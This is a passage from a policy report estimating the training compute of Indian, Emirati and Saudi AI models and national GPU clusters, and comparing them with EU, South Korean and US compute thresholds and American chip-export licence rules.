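BharatGen also built Param 2, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters, from scratch. Its training compute is harder to estimate without the number of active parameters or training tokens. If it uses between a tenth and a fifth of its parameters for each token and was trained on 5 to 20 trillion tokens, its training compute was between 5.1 × 10^22 and 4.1 × 10^23 FLOP.

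The hardware method gives a much higher figure for Param 2. BharatGen's chief executive, Rishi Bal, said in *'Most real-world use cases don't need trillion-parameter AI'* (Padmanabhan, 2026) that the project had been using roughly 4,000 GPUs for over a month. At 40 percent utilization, 4,000 H100s would perform 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, ten times the upper end of the architecture-based range. The chips may have run at much lower utilization, as SK Telecom's did, or spent much of the month on tests and restarts.

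All the compute figures in the table are estimates by the architecture method.

| Model | Starting point | Parameters: total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Factor to 10^25 | Factor to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 30B | From scratch | 30 / 2.4 | 16 | 2.3 × 10^23 | 43 | 434 |
| Sarvam 105B | From scratch | 105 / 10.3 | 12 | 7.4 × 10^23 | 13 | 135 |
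| Sarvam 7B (July 2026) | Not found | 7 / 7 assumed | 2 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 119 | 1,190 |
| Sarvam 70B (July 2026) | Not found | 70 / 70 assumed | 2 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 12 | 119 |
| Param-1 | From scratch | 2.9 / 2.9 assumed | 5 | 8.7 × 10^22 | 115 | 1,150 |
| Param 2 | From scratch | 17 / 1.7 to 3.4 assumed | 5 to 20 assumed | 5.1 × 10^22 to 4.1 × 10^23 | 25 to 196 | 245 to 1,960 |

The largest Indian models used about half as much compute as SK Telecom's A.X K2, and none comes close to 10^25 FLOP.

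### What the pool could train

The chips could support far larger training runs. The next table gives the compute for a single 100-day run if every GPU were an H100 at 40 percent utilization.

| Chips | Number | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole national pool | 38,231 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| BharatGen's allocation | 13,640 | 4.7 × 10^25 |
| Sarvam's allocation | 4,096 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

On paper, the whole pool could pass the South Korean and American thresholds of 10^26 FLOP in about 11 weeks. The actual time depends on which chips the pool contains. Some, such as Intel's Gaudi 2, are slower than an H100, while others, such as the 8,192 B200s that Yotta won approval to supply, are more than twice as fast. The 14,376 H100s and H200s in the first bidding round would alone reach 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

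BharatGen's allocation could supply about a third as much training compute as the whole pool, still nearly five times the EU's upper threshold. It would pass 10^25 FLOP in three weeks and, if BharatGen kept all the chips busy, 10^26 in seven months. But it's doubtful that BharatGen can pay for that. Analytics India Magazine's *BharatGen’s ‘Recipe’ for Building a Trillion Parameters Indic Model* puts BharatGen's funding at close to ₹1,000 crore, most of it for computing. Even spending all of it on H100s at ₹140 an hour would buy only about 71 million GPU-hours, enough to run 13,640 chips for 60 percent of a year.

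Sarvam's allocation is better documented, and it shows an equally wide gap between the compute available and the compute used to train models. Over six months, its 4,096 chips could have performed 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Pre-training the 30- and 105-billion-parameter models used about 4 percent of that. If utilization was as low as the 12 percent estimated for A.X K2, the share was about an eighth. Test runs, synthetic text generation, reinforcement learning and other models must have used some of the rest, and late delivery of the chips may explain more of it.

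### Why the models stay small

Sharing the chips among many users limits the size of a run, since a chip reserved for a university isn't available to Sarvam. The chips also belong to about 15 companies, sit in different data centers and come from at least five manufacturers. SK Telecom's H200s lost much of their speed exchanging data even inside a single cluster, and a run spread across several companies' sites would lose more. The practical limit is therefore the number of matching chips that one supplier can connect in one place. Sarvam's 4,096 H100s all came from Yotta. BharatGen's 13,640 would have exceeded the first bidding round's total of 12,896 H100s from ten companies.

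Rationing can't be the whole explanation, however, because India now has chips to spare. Few Indian teams seem able to keep thousands of them in use, and a senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that the country did not have enough demand for GPUs. The government plans to let suppliers sell GPU time to customers anywhere in the world, at commercial rates, until Indian demand rises. In the latest bidding round, it will also buy five years of GPU time in advance and allocate it as applications arrive.

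BharatGen's leaders describe the same problem from a developer's point of view. Bal told Analytics India Magazine that the team would spend 12 months building a research community before it attempted a trillion-parameter model. Training text is also scarce. BharatGen has sent staff to persuade publishers and radio stations in the state of Madhya Pradesh to contribute material. Bal expects this material to be of high quality, but perhaps not to reach trillions of tokens. He also doubts that most customers need a very large model. A developer that wants to serve 22 languages cheaply has good reason to train a small one.

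Both developers nonetheless plan to build trillion-parameter models. Sarvam announced in July 2026 that it would build one from scratch (Kanchwala, *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model*). If a tenth of the model's parameters are active, as in Sarvam's current largest model, and it trains on the same 12 trillion tokens, training would take 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on 17 trillion tokens would put it over the EU's upper threshold. A design like A.X K2's, with about a twentieth of its parameters active, would need about half as much compute in each case. At 40 percent utilization, Sarvam's original 4,096 chips could finish the 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP run in 51 days, so Sarvam wouldn't need a larger share of the pool.

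### The supercomputer from the United Arab Emirates

India may soon have a large machine built as a single system. In February 2026 the Emirati technology group G42 agreed to set up an 8-exaflop supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and the American chip company Cerebras. India and the UAE formalized the deal in May, during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi. Joshi (2026) reports in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay, that Emirati capital will pay for the machine, while Indian rules will govern it and require its data to stay in the country.

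Eight exaflops, or 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, means little without the numerical precision, which Joshi's essay doesn't give. The figure almost certainly refers to the low-precision arithmetic used for AI. Scientific supercomputers are ranked in 64-bit arithmetic, and the fastest on the November 2025 ranking, El Capitan in California, ran at about 1.8 exaflops. At eight exaflops in 64-bit arithmetic, the Indian machine would be more than four times as fast as El Capitan, but Joshi says only that it will rank among India's most powerful AI systems.

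If the figure is a 16-bit peak, the machine is equivalent to about 8,000 H100s and could perform 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at 40 percent utilization. If it is an 8-bit peak and a developer trains in 16-bit, the total would be about half that, or 1.4 × 10^25. Ordinary training would be slower still if the peak includes multiplications by zero that the chip skips, as manufacturers' figures sometimes do. On the 16-bit reading, the new machine is smaller than BharatGen's allocation, but it would be much easier to use for one large run. The government has separately ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system for a data center in Delhi. If that is also a 16-bit peak, the system could perform 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at the same utilization, about five times what Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model needed.

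### Regulation without a compute threshold

India has so far chosen not to regulate AI models by size. The electronics ministry's governance guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for the time being, relied on existing laws and voluntary measures, and contained no training-compute threshold. That same month, *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) described the country's regulatory framework as still evolving. In July 2026 the government was setting up an IndiaAI Safety Institute to research AI safety and governance, according to *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026).

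The Mission gives officials some of the information that a threshold would. A developer who wants thousands of subsidized chips must apply for them, so the ministry knows roughly how large a training run could be before it begins. The government was also set to take a 1 to 2 percent stake in Sarvam in return for computing support, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. But Sarvam's funding round at the time was worth $300 million, enough to rent a large cluster privately. If Sarvam did that, the ministry would have no application to review.

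For now, only foreign compute thresholds matter to Indian developers. Sarvam's 30- and 105-billion-parameter models were both trained with more compute than the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold, and anyone in Europe can download them.

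## United Arab Emirates: Falcon, G42 and the difference between hosting and training

India has more chips than its developers can use, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) may soon have a much larger surplus. Abu Dhabi is planning one of the world's largest AI data centers, while the largest known training run by an Emirati developer used about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Lack of money is not the obstacle, since Joshi puts the country's reported AI spending at home and abroad since the start of 2024 at $148 billion.

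Three organizations do most of the UAE's AI work. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research center in Abu Dhabi, develops the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) develops the K2 models at its Institute of Foundation Models, which it founded in May 2025 and which has staff in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to *K2 Horizon* (Cornelißen, 2026). G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, builds data centers and develops the Arabic-language Jais models with partners.

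Outsiders often confuse G42 with the Technology Innovation Institute, which developed Falcon. Joshi lists Falcon among G42's models, while MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index* correctly credits it to the institute. The mistake would matter to a regulator because thresholds apply to each model separately and the duties fall on its developer.

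### Training compute since 2023

The UAE had a very large model early. The Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in September 2023, a dense model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (1.8 × 10^11) × (3.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about twice the estimate for SK Telecom's A.X K1, which came more than two years later.

The institute's later models have far fewer parameters than Falcon 180B. The largest version of Falcon-H1, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, which comes to at most 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute hardly changed from Falcon 180B because the institute cut the parameter count by four fifths but used about five times as much text. Falcon-Emirati, released in October 2026, is a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect, according to the Abu Dhabi newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026).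 A model of that size would need 90 trillion tokens to match Falcon 180B's compute.

The K2 models started with less training compute and grew more. The first had 65 billion parameters and took about 35 percent less compute than Meta's Llama 2 70B, according to *LLM360 K2* (2025). Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, which took 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so the first K2 took about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

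Its successor took more than ten times as much compute. *K2-V2* (2025), by the university's K2 Team, describes a dense model with 70 billion parameters, pre-trained on 12.25 trillion tokens. It then went through 2.72 trillion tokens of mid-training, a stage between pre-training and post-training that uses more selective data and longer documents. The two stages together took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

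The newest base models came out in September 2026. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers six models. The flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, but it activates only 23.6 billion of them for each token, so training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The dense 32-billion-parameter model in the same family took nearly twice that, 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone looking for the model closest to a compute threshold would probably check the flagship first and miss that the dense model is closer.

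All the compute figures in the table are estimates by the architecture method. They include mid-training where the developer reports it.

| Model | Year | Parameters: total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Factor to 10^25 | Factor to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 / 180 | 3.5 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 2.6 | 26 |
| K2 (first model) | 2024 | 65 / 65 | 1.4 (implied) | 5.5 × 10^23 | 18 | 183 |
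| Falcon-H1 34B | 2025 | 34 / 34 | Up to 18 | Up to 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 | 27 |
| K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 / 70 | 15.0 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.6 | 16 |
| K2-Horizon 32B | 2026 | 32 / 32 | 23.8 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 2.2 | 22 |
| K2-Horizon 36B | 2026 | 36 / 4.7 | 23.8 | 6.7 × 10^23 | 15 | 150 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 2026 | 376 / 23.6 | 17.0 | 2.4 × 10^24 | 4.2 | 42 |

The compute used in the largest Emirati training run has grown by a factor of about 1.7 since 2023, and the 2026 models used less than that peak. The world's leading models are now trained with roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 160 times as much as K2-V2.

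However, the largest run alone understates how much the university now trains. The K2 Team used about 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train the six K2-Horizon models. Each model was well below the EU's upper threshold, but a single model trained with all of that compute would have come within 10% of it.

The family also includes an unusually good test of whether compute tracks ability. The team trained the dense 32-billion-parameter model and a sparse 36-billion-parameter one on the same 22 trillion tokens with the same recipe, but the sparse model used about a seventh as much compute. At the end of pre-training, it trailed the dense model by only 1.2 to 3.7 points on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, common sense and programming. A compute threshold set between the two would cover the dense model and exempt the sparse one, despite their similar scores.

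### How close K2-V2 came to 10^25 FLOP

K2-V2 is closer to the EU's upper threshold than any of the Korean or Indian models, and 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the low end of what its chips did. One reason is attention, the computation relating each token to earlier ones, which the formula omits. It matters more than usual here, because the K2 Team trained K2-V2 on sequences of up to 524,288 tokens. For a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, attention adds up to:

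6 × sequence length × 8,192 × 80 FLOP per token

In the main run, with sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention adds 3.2 × 10^10 FLOP per token, or 8 percent of the 4.2 × 10^11 given by the formula. In the last stage of mid-training it adds 2.1 × 10^12 per token, five times the formula's figure. Over all the stages, attention adds 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which raises the total to about 7.3 × 10^24. The true addition is smaller if the team masked attention between separate documents in the same sequence.

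Like SK Telecom, the team recalculated intermediate results during pre-training to save memory, which adds about a third to the main run's compute. Including attention and recalculation brings the total to about 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A hardware-based estimate would be close to that if its utilization figure included the repeated work. The European Commission accepts an error of 30 percent, so a developer could report 9.1 × 10^24 for a model whose true figure is above 10^25.

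The compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to count. K2-Horizon's training text includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens. Assuming a dense 32-billion-parameter model, generating them would have taken 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP, not including discarded drafts. The EU's exclusion for publicly accessible data may cover this compute, because the K2 Team publishes its data. Cornelißen found the promised data still missing the day after the models' release, but by November the team listed 21.6 terabytes as available. It's unclear whether a developer can exclude the compute it used to generate data by releasing that data.

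A model's total training compute may be a poor guide to its ability. Mid-training added 22 percent to K2-V2's token count, and during that stage the model's score on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 0 to 47 percent. Much of the new material was worked solutions written by Chinese and American open-weight models, so K2-V2 benefited from computation that other developers had done.

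### K2 Think and Jais 3 start from finished models

The university and G42 borrowed more heavily for K2 Think, which they released in September 2025. Its developers built the first version from Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than from the K2 base models, despite the name. They trained it further to reason through problems step by step. *A Small LLM K2 Think from the UAE Challenges Global Giants* (Bordoloi, 2025) presented the result as a compact Emirati rival to Western models.

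Alibaba did most of the computation behind K2 Think by training its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. That model has about 32.5 billion parameters and was trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. A cumulative count includes all of this and puts K2 Think level with Falcon 180B. Counting only the Emirati team's further training would give a far smaller number, since such training usually takes at most a few percent of the original run's compute. The EU has a separate test for when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

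Jais 1, with up to 30 billion parameters, was trained from scratch, the next set of Jais models was adapted from Llama 2, and Jais 2, with up to 70 billion parameters, was again trained from scratch. For *Jais 3* (2026), the university, G42's Inception42 and Cerebras further trained all six finished K2-Horizon models on Arabic and English. The 32-billion-parameter version starts with 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute from its K2-Horizon base, and each additional trillion tokens adds about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

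The inherited compute here is Emirati, so counting it cumulatively at least assigns it to the right country. The Jais team also had good reason not to train from scratch. Natural Arabic web text and literature made up only about 19 percent of its main training mixture, because there is far too little of it to fill the token budget. Translated and synthetic text made up about 38 percent. The adapted models still scored 9 to 35 points higher on Arabic tests than the K2-Horizon models they came from. A government that mainly wants a model fluent in its own language can get one by adapting an existing model, with a small fraction of the compute needed to train a new base model.

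### Stargate UAE

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data center. G42 was to lead a consortium with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). Zanon (2026) reported in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand.

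The 1-gigawatt cluster is called Stargate UAE, after the American data-center venture led by OpenAI. According to the partners' 2025 announcement, G42 would build it, and OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle would operate it. The announcement left open who would own the chips and how much capacity Emirati developers could rent. Exporting the chips to the UAE requires American licences.

It is still uncertain how much capacity is operating. The partners expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026, a target that EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* repeated in late October. On November 17, a newswire release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described that phase as due this year. Neither shows that the phase is running or gives the number of installed chips.

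The war with Iran may also change the design. Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and a month later Iran's armed forces named Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that planners now want a network of smaller sites, some underground. Reuters relied on six unnamed sources and could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

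Power is enough for a rough estimate of what the first phase could train. Assume that 200 megawatts is the power of the whole site and that each chip needs 2.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The site then holds 80,000 chips. The partners announced Nvidia's GB300 systems, whose chips have a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, 100 days of training gives:

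80,000 × (8.64 × 10^6 seconds) × (2.5 × 10^15) × 0.4 ≈ 6.9 × 10^26 FLOP

That is nearly seven times the South Korean and American thresholds, using one fifth of the planned cluster. The same machine could repeat K2-V2's training computation of 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in under a day. Even at the 12 percent utilization estimated for A.X K2, it would reach 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

The next table uses the same assumptions to show how much of the site a developer would need for 100 days.

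| Share of the site | Chips | Power | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough for the EU's upper threshold | 1,160 | 3 megawatts | 10^25 |
| Enough for the South Korean and American thresholds | 11,600 | 29 megawatts | 10^26 |
| First phase | 80,000 | 200 megawatts | 6.9 × 10^26 |
| Whole of Stargate UAE | 400,000 | 1 gigawatt | 3.5 × 10^27 |

Splitting the campus across distant sites would make the largest runs harder, because the chips would exchange data more slowly. But it would do little to keep runs under the thresholds, since one 29-megawatt site could still perform more than 10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

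### Hosting a large run and training a large model

If OpenAI used a sixth of the first phase for 100 days to train a model with just over 10^26 FLOP, the chips, electricity and building would be in Abu Dhabi, but the UAE's own developers would be no closer to the threshold. Laws that set duties by training compute would place those duties on OpenAI, which designed the model and would release it. G42, as landlord, and the Emirati state, as host, would not take on a developer's duties by supplying the machines.

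Emirati developers can also train models on a foreign company's hardware. The Technology Innovation Institute trained Falcon 180B on chips rented from Amazon's cloud, and Falcon is still considered an Emirati model. If the institute used more than 10^25 FLOP to train a model on a larger cluster rented abroad, the EU's duties would apply to the institute as soon as it put the model on the European market.

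A company that owns the machines can still be responsible for the model. The EU's definition of a provider includes a company that has a model developed for it and markets it under its own name. If G42 commissioned a large model from an American laboratory and sold it as its own, G42 would be the provider even if its engineers had done none of the training.

Much of Stargate UAE may never train models. EconoTimes reported that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible export business for the country. Selling such services means running trained models for customers, so a cluster could use 10^27 FLOP a year answering questions without bringing any model closer to a training-compute threshold.

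Hosting matters under rules that apply to hardware. On the assumptions above, the first phase would peak at 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s, 200 times the higher of the two cluster limits in the treaty proposals discussed earlier. American export rules also cover where chips go and who controls them. A country that hosts a lot of computing can therefore face heavy obligations as a host even if its developers face light ones.

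Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, believe the UAE deliberately gave up hope of full technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI and investment in infrastructure. They think Abu Dhabi bargained well, but warn that a junior partner has few options if the larger one changes its priorities. The practical question for Emirati model developers is how much of the new capacity they will get. About 1,160 of the 80,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

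MBZUAI already has a model design and a training dataset that together would reach the threshold. Training a dense model the size of K2-V2 on the 23.8 trillion tokens that the K2 Team used for its 32-billion-parameter model would take 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. But the team has recently moved toward a flagship that activates a third as many parameters as K2-V2. If it keeps to such designs, it could use more chips to train additional models or run more experiments, with each model still below the threshold.

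## Saudi Arabia: HUMAIN and the conditions on its American chips

Saudi Arabia's largest known training run used about a sixth as much compute as the UAE's. But like the UAE, it is building data centers, mostly with American chips, that could train far larger models. It can import those chips only with US export licenses, which are required whatever size of model the buyer plans to train.

The Saudi program centers on HUMAIN, a company launched in May 2025 by the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. HUMAIN builds data centers, rents out computing power and offers AI models. The state oil company Aramco took 49 percent of the company in November 2026, leaving the fund with 51 percent (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). HUMAIN has begun preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Arab News' *From launch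 to IPO* (2026).

### ALLaM's training compute

HUMAIN's main model family, ALLaM, is older than the company. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, developed it. Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), in *ALLaM*, describe four dense models. SDAIA adapted three of them from Meta's Llama 2 and trained the fourth from scratch, on 4 trillion tokens of English followed by 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English:

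6 × (7 × 10^9) × (5.2 × 10^12) ≈ 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP

The most capable version available to the public has 34 billion parameters. HUMAIN offers it only through its own chat service, according to *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B*. Conference slides by Bari and colleagues show that SDAIA trained this model from scratch too. Labels on the slides suggest the same two token counts, which would put its training compute at about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

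That total may have grown since, because SDAIA left the main training run open-ended. For a product release, the team copied the model, finished training the copy on Arabic and English text, and then went back to the main run. A later release would include more of the main run's compute, but none of the compute used to finish the earlier copy. One long run can produce several models with different totals, and a regulator would have to work out each total separately.

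All compute figures in the next table are estimated with the architecture method. The inherited compute is what Meta used to train Llama 2 on 2 trillion tokens, and the last two columns include it.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Saudi training tokens (trillions) | New compute (FLOP) | Inherited compute (FLOP) | Factor to 10^25 | Factor to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B, from Llama 2 | 7 | 1.2 | 5.0 × 10^22 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 74 | 744 |
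| ALLaM 13B, from Llama 2 | 13 | 1.2 | 9.4 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 40 | 401 |
| ALLaM 70B, from Llama 2 | 70 | 0.6 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 9.2 | 92 |
| ALLaM 7B, from scratch | 7 | 5.2 | 2.2 × 10^23 | None | 46 | 458 |
| ALLaM 34B, from scratch | 34 | 5.2 (from slide labels) | 1.1 × 10^24 | None | 9.4 | 94 |

The two smaller adapted models pass the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP only because of Meta's compute.

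SDAIA also published hardware figures that provide a check. Training took about 5 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s, each achieving 1.35 to 1.67 × 10^14 FLOP/s (43 to 54 percent of its peak), for a total of 2.4 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The four models in the paper account for only a fifth to a quarter of that total. Experiments and fine-tuning probably used much of the rest, and the 34-billion-parameter model may have used some. Even a single model trained with all of those chip-hours would have stayed well below 10^25 FLOP.

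ALLaM needed so little compute partly because of how it divides Arabic text. Llama 2 often splits Arabic words into single letters, so a common two-word greeting takes 11 tokens. SDAIA added Arabic words and word parts to the vocabulary, which cut the greeting to two tokens. According to the slides, 230 billion words come to 308 billion tokens with the new vocabulary and 1.2 trillion with the old one. The change therefore let SDAIA train on the same text with about a quarter of the compute.

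In September 2026 HUMAIN released its newest Arabic model, humain-m3, which it had commissioned from the Chinese developer MiniMax, according to TradeArabia's *HUMAIN unveils frontier Arabic language model developed by MiniMax* (2026). An automatically generated news brief, DoNews' *沙特HUMAIN发布阿拉伯语大模型humain-m3* (2026), describes it as built on the MiniMax-M3 architecture and trained on Arabic text on the scale of a trillion tokens. If humain-m3 activates 10 billion parameters for each token, as MiniMax's earlier M2 did, training on each trillion tokens took 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The total also depends on whether MiniMax started from an already trained model.

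If HUMAIN placed humain-m3 on the European market, it would be the model's provider under EU law. It would then be accountable for a training run that MiniMax carried out, and it would need MiniMax's records to report the compute accurately.

### From announced chips to running chips

HUMAIN has announced far more computing capacity than it has switched on. In November 2025, the company and Nvidia announced plans for up to 600,000 chips over three years, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. Some of those would go to the United States, but the companies did not say how many. HUMAIN aims for 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, while all the data centers in Saudi Arabia, including those that do no AI work, drew 467 megawatts in early 2026, according to ministry figures in IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized*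 (2026).

Construction has started on some of the sites. HUMAIN and its partner DataVolt are building the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5-gigawatt campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that another 100-megawatt project, in Riyadh, was still out to tender in October 2026. In November a state fund agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $293 million for chips drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for grid connections that could eventually serve 1 gigawatt. Nexithon Technologies, in *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), takes this as a sign that HUMAIN expects grid connections to limit it more than chips will.

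Two groups of chips were working by September 2026. One is a cluster of Nvidia B300s, which Saudi ministries and companies rent. HUMAIN reports that more than 90 percent of this cluster is in use, according to Middle East AI News, but that figure does not measure the chips' utilization during training. The other consists of AMD MI355X chips, which were also serving customers, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027.

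The next Nvidia delivery is better documented. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* reports 14 megawatts of B300s, or about 6,000 chips, starting in the last quarter of 2026. Another 70 megawatts of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, or about 21,000 chips, would follow in mid-2027, subject to final agreements. HUMAIN's own cloud would get the B300s and 20 megawatts of the Rubin chips, for a total of 34 megawatts. HUMAIN expects its cloud to reach 35 megawatts by mid-2027, which leaves only about 1 megawatt for other chips. So the cluster running in September was either very small or an early part of the 14 megawatts.

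The next table shows how much compute one 100-day training run could use at each stage. It assumes 40 percent utilization and a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, which is about right for a GB300 or an MI355X and slightly high for a B300. The chip count for 25 megawatts is based on the power per chip in the 14-megawatt B300 phase.

| Stage | Chips | Compute in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
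| Announced for Saudi Arabia and the US | Up to 600,000 | 5.2 × 10^27 |
| Licensed by the US in November 2025 | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| Covered by the November 2026 chip loan | About 10,700 | 9.3 × 10^25 |
| Deliveries from late 2026 | About 6,000 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Running in September 2026 | Number not found | 8.6 × 10^24 per 1,000 chips |

HUMAIN's running chips probably already provide more computing power than ALLaM's training required. A thousand of them could repeat the training of the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM model in 12 days. Once the 6,000 B300s are in place, HUMAIN could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in three weeks if it took the chips away from its paying customers.

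Foreign companies are likely to use much of HUMAIN's next capacity. In the Rubin phase, 50 of the 70 megawatts would go to an unnamed American customer. The Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius is the first customer for the Oxagon campus, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026), and may take up to 50 megawatts from late 2027. HUMAIN has also promised at least 50 megawatts to the Canadian developer Cohere for its next models, as Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* reported. With chips like the B300, that would be enough for 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, so the first model above 10^26 FLOP trained in Saudi Arabia could easily be Canadian, with HUMAIN only hosting the training.

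Some of the announced hardware will never train a large model. LM Market Cap's *HUMAIN's ALLaM* (2026) lists a deal for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm chips, which Qualcomm designed to run models that are already trained.

### Who needs an American licence

The US Commerce Department has required licences for sending advanced AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE since late 2023, when it extended its controls on China to dozens of other countries. South Korea, India, France and Switzerland are not among them. The seller or shipper applies for the licence, but the buyer has to accept its terms. Anyone who later moves the chips to another restricted country also needs permission.

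Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its speed. The Commerce Department multiplies the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Data-center chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled, and even one requires a licence, whether or not its owner trains a model. An A100 in 16-bit arithmetic scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000, just over the limit. An H100 scores nearly 16,000 and a GB300 at least 40,000.

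In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved purchases by HUMAIN and the UAE's G42 of the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. This is a small share of what either country plans. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) puts the need at roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt. G42's approval covers less than half of the 80,000 chips estimated above for Stargate's first phase, though American companies can obtain their own licences for chips they run in the UAE, as Microsoft has done. Either approval would still allow a training run three times as large as the South Korean and American thresholds.

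The department made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its Bureau of Industry and Security would settle with the companies and then monitor. The department did not publish the requirements with the announcement. The Middle East Institute urged it to publish them, and suggested public standards for physical security, cybersecurity and keeping technology out of restricted countries. The institute's main concern was that chipmakers and data-center companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen. Outsiders also can't tell whether the reports cover what customers do with the chips. If they do, American officials might learn of a very large training run in Riyadh or Abu Dhabi before any AI regulator does.

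The hidden terms matter most for remote customers. American export rules don't generally treat renting out a chip over the internet as an export, because the chip stays where it is. If MiniMax wanted to train its next model from Shanghai on HUMAIN's machines, any general ban on doing so would probably have to come from the licence conditions. This scenario is plausible, since Al-Monitor's *Saudi Arabia taps China’s MiniMax for Arabic AI model* (2026) describes the kingdom as deepening its AI ties with China while it pursues American partnerships.

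HUMAIN began running its approved chips during 2026, and its latest plans may already need more than the approval allows. The 27,000 chips in the October plan are fewer than the 35,000 approved. But Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) described the ceiling in terms of computing power, and a Rubin chip is roughly three times as fast as a GB300 in low-precision arithmetic, according to Nvidia's specifications. Measured by computing power, the plan is equivalent to about 69,000 GB300s, nearly twice the ceiling. Without the American customer's share, it is equivalent to about 24,000, which is under the ceiling. How much HUMAIN can install under the approval may therefore depend on whether that customer has its own licence.

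### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

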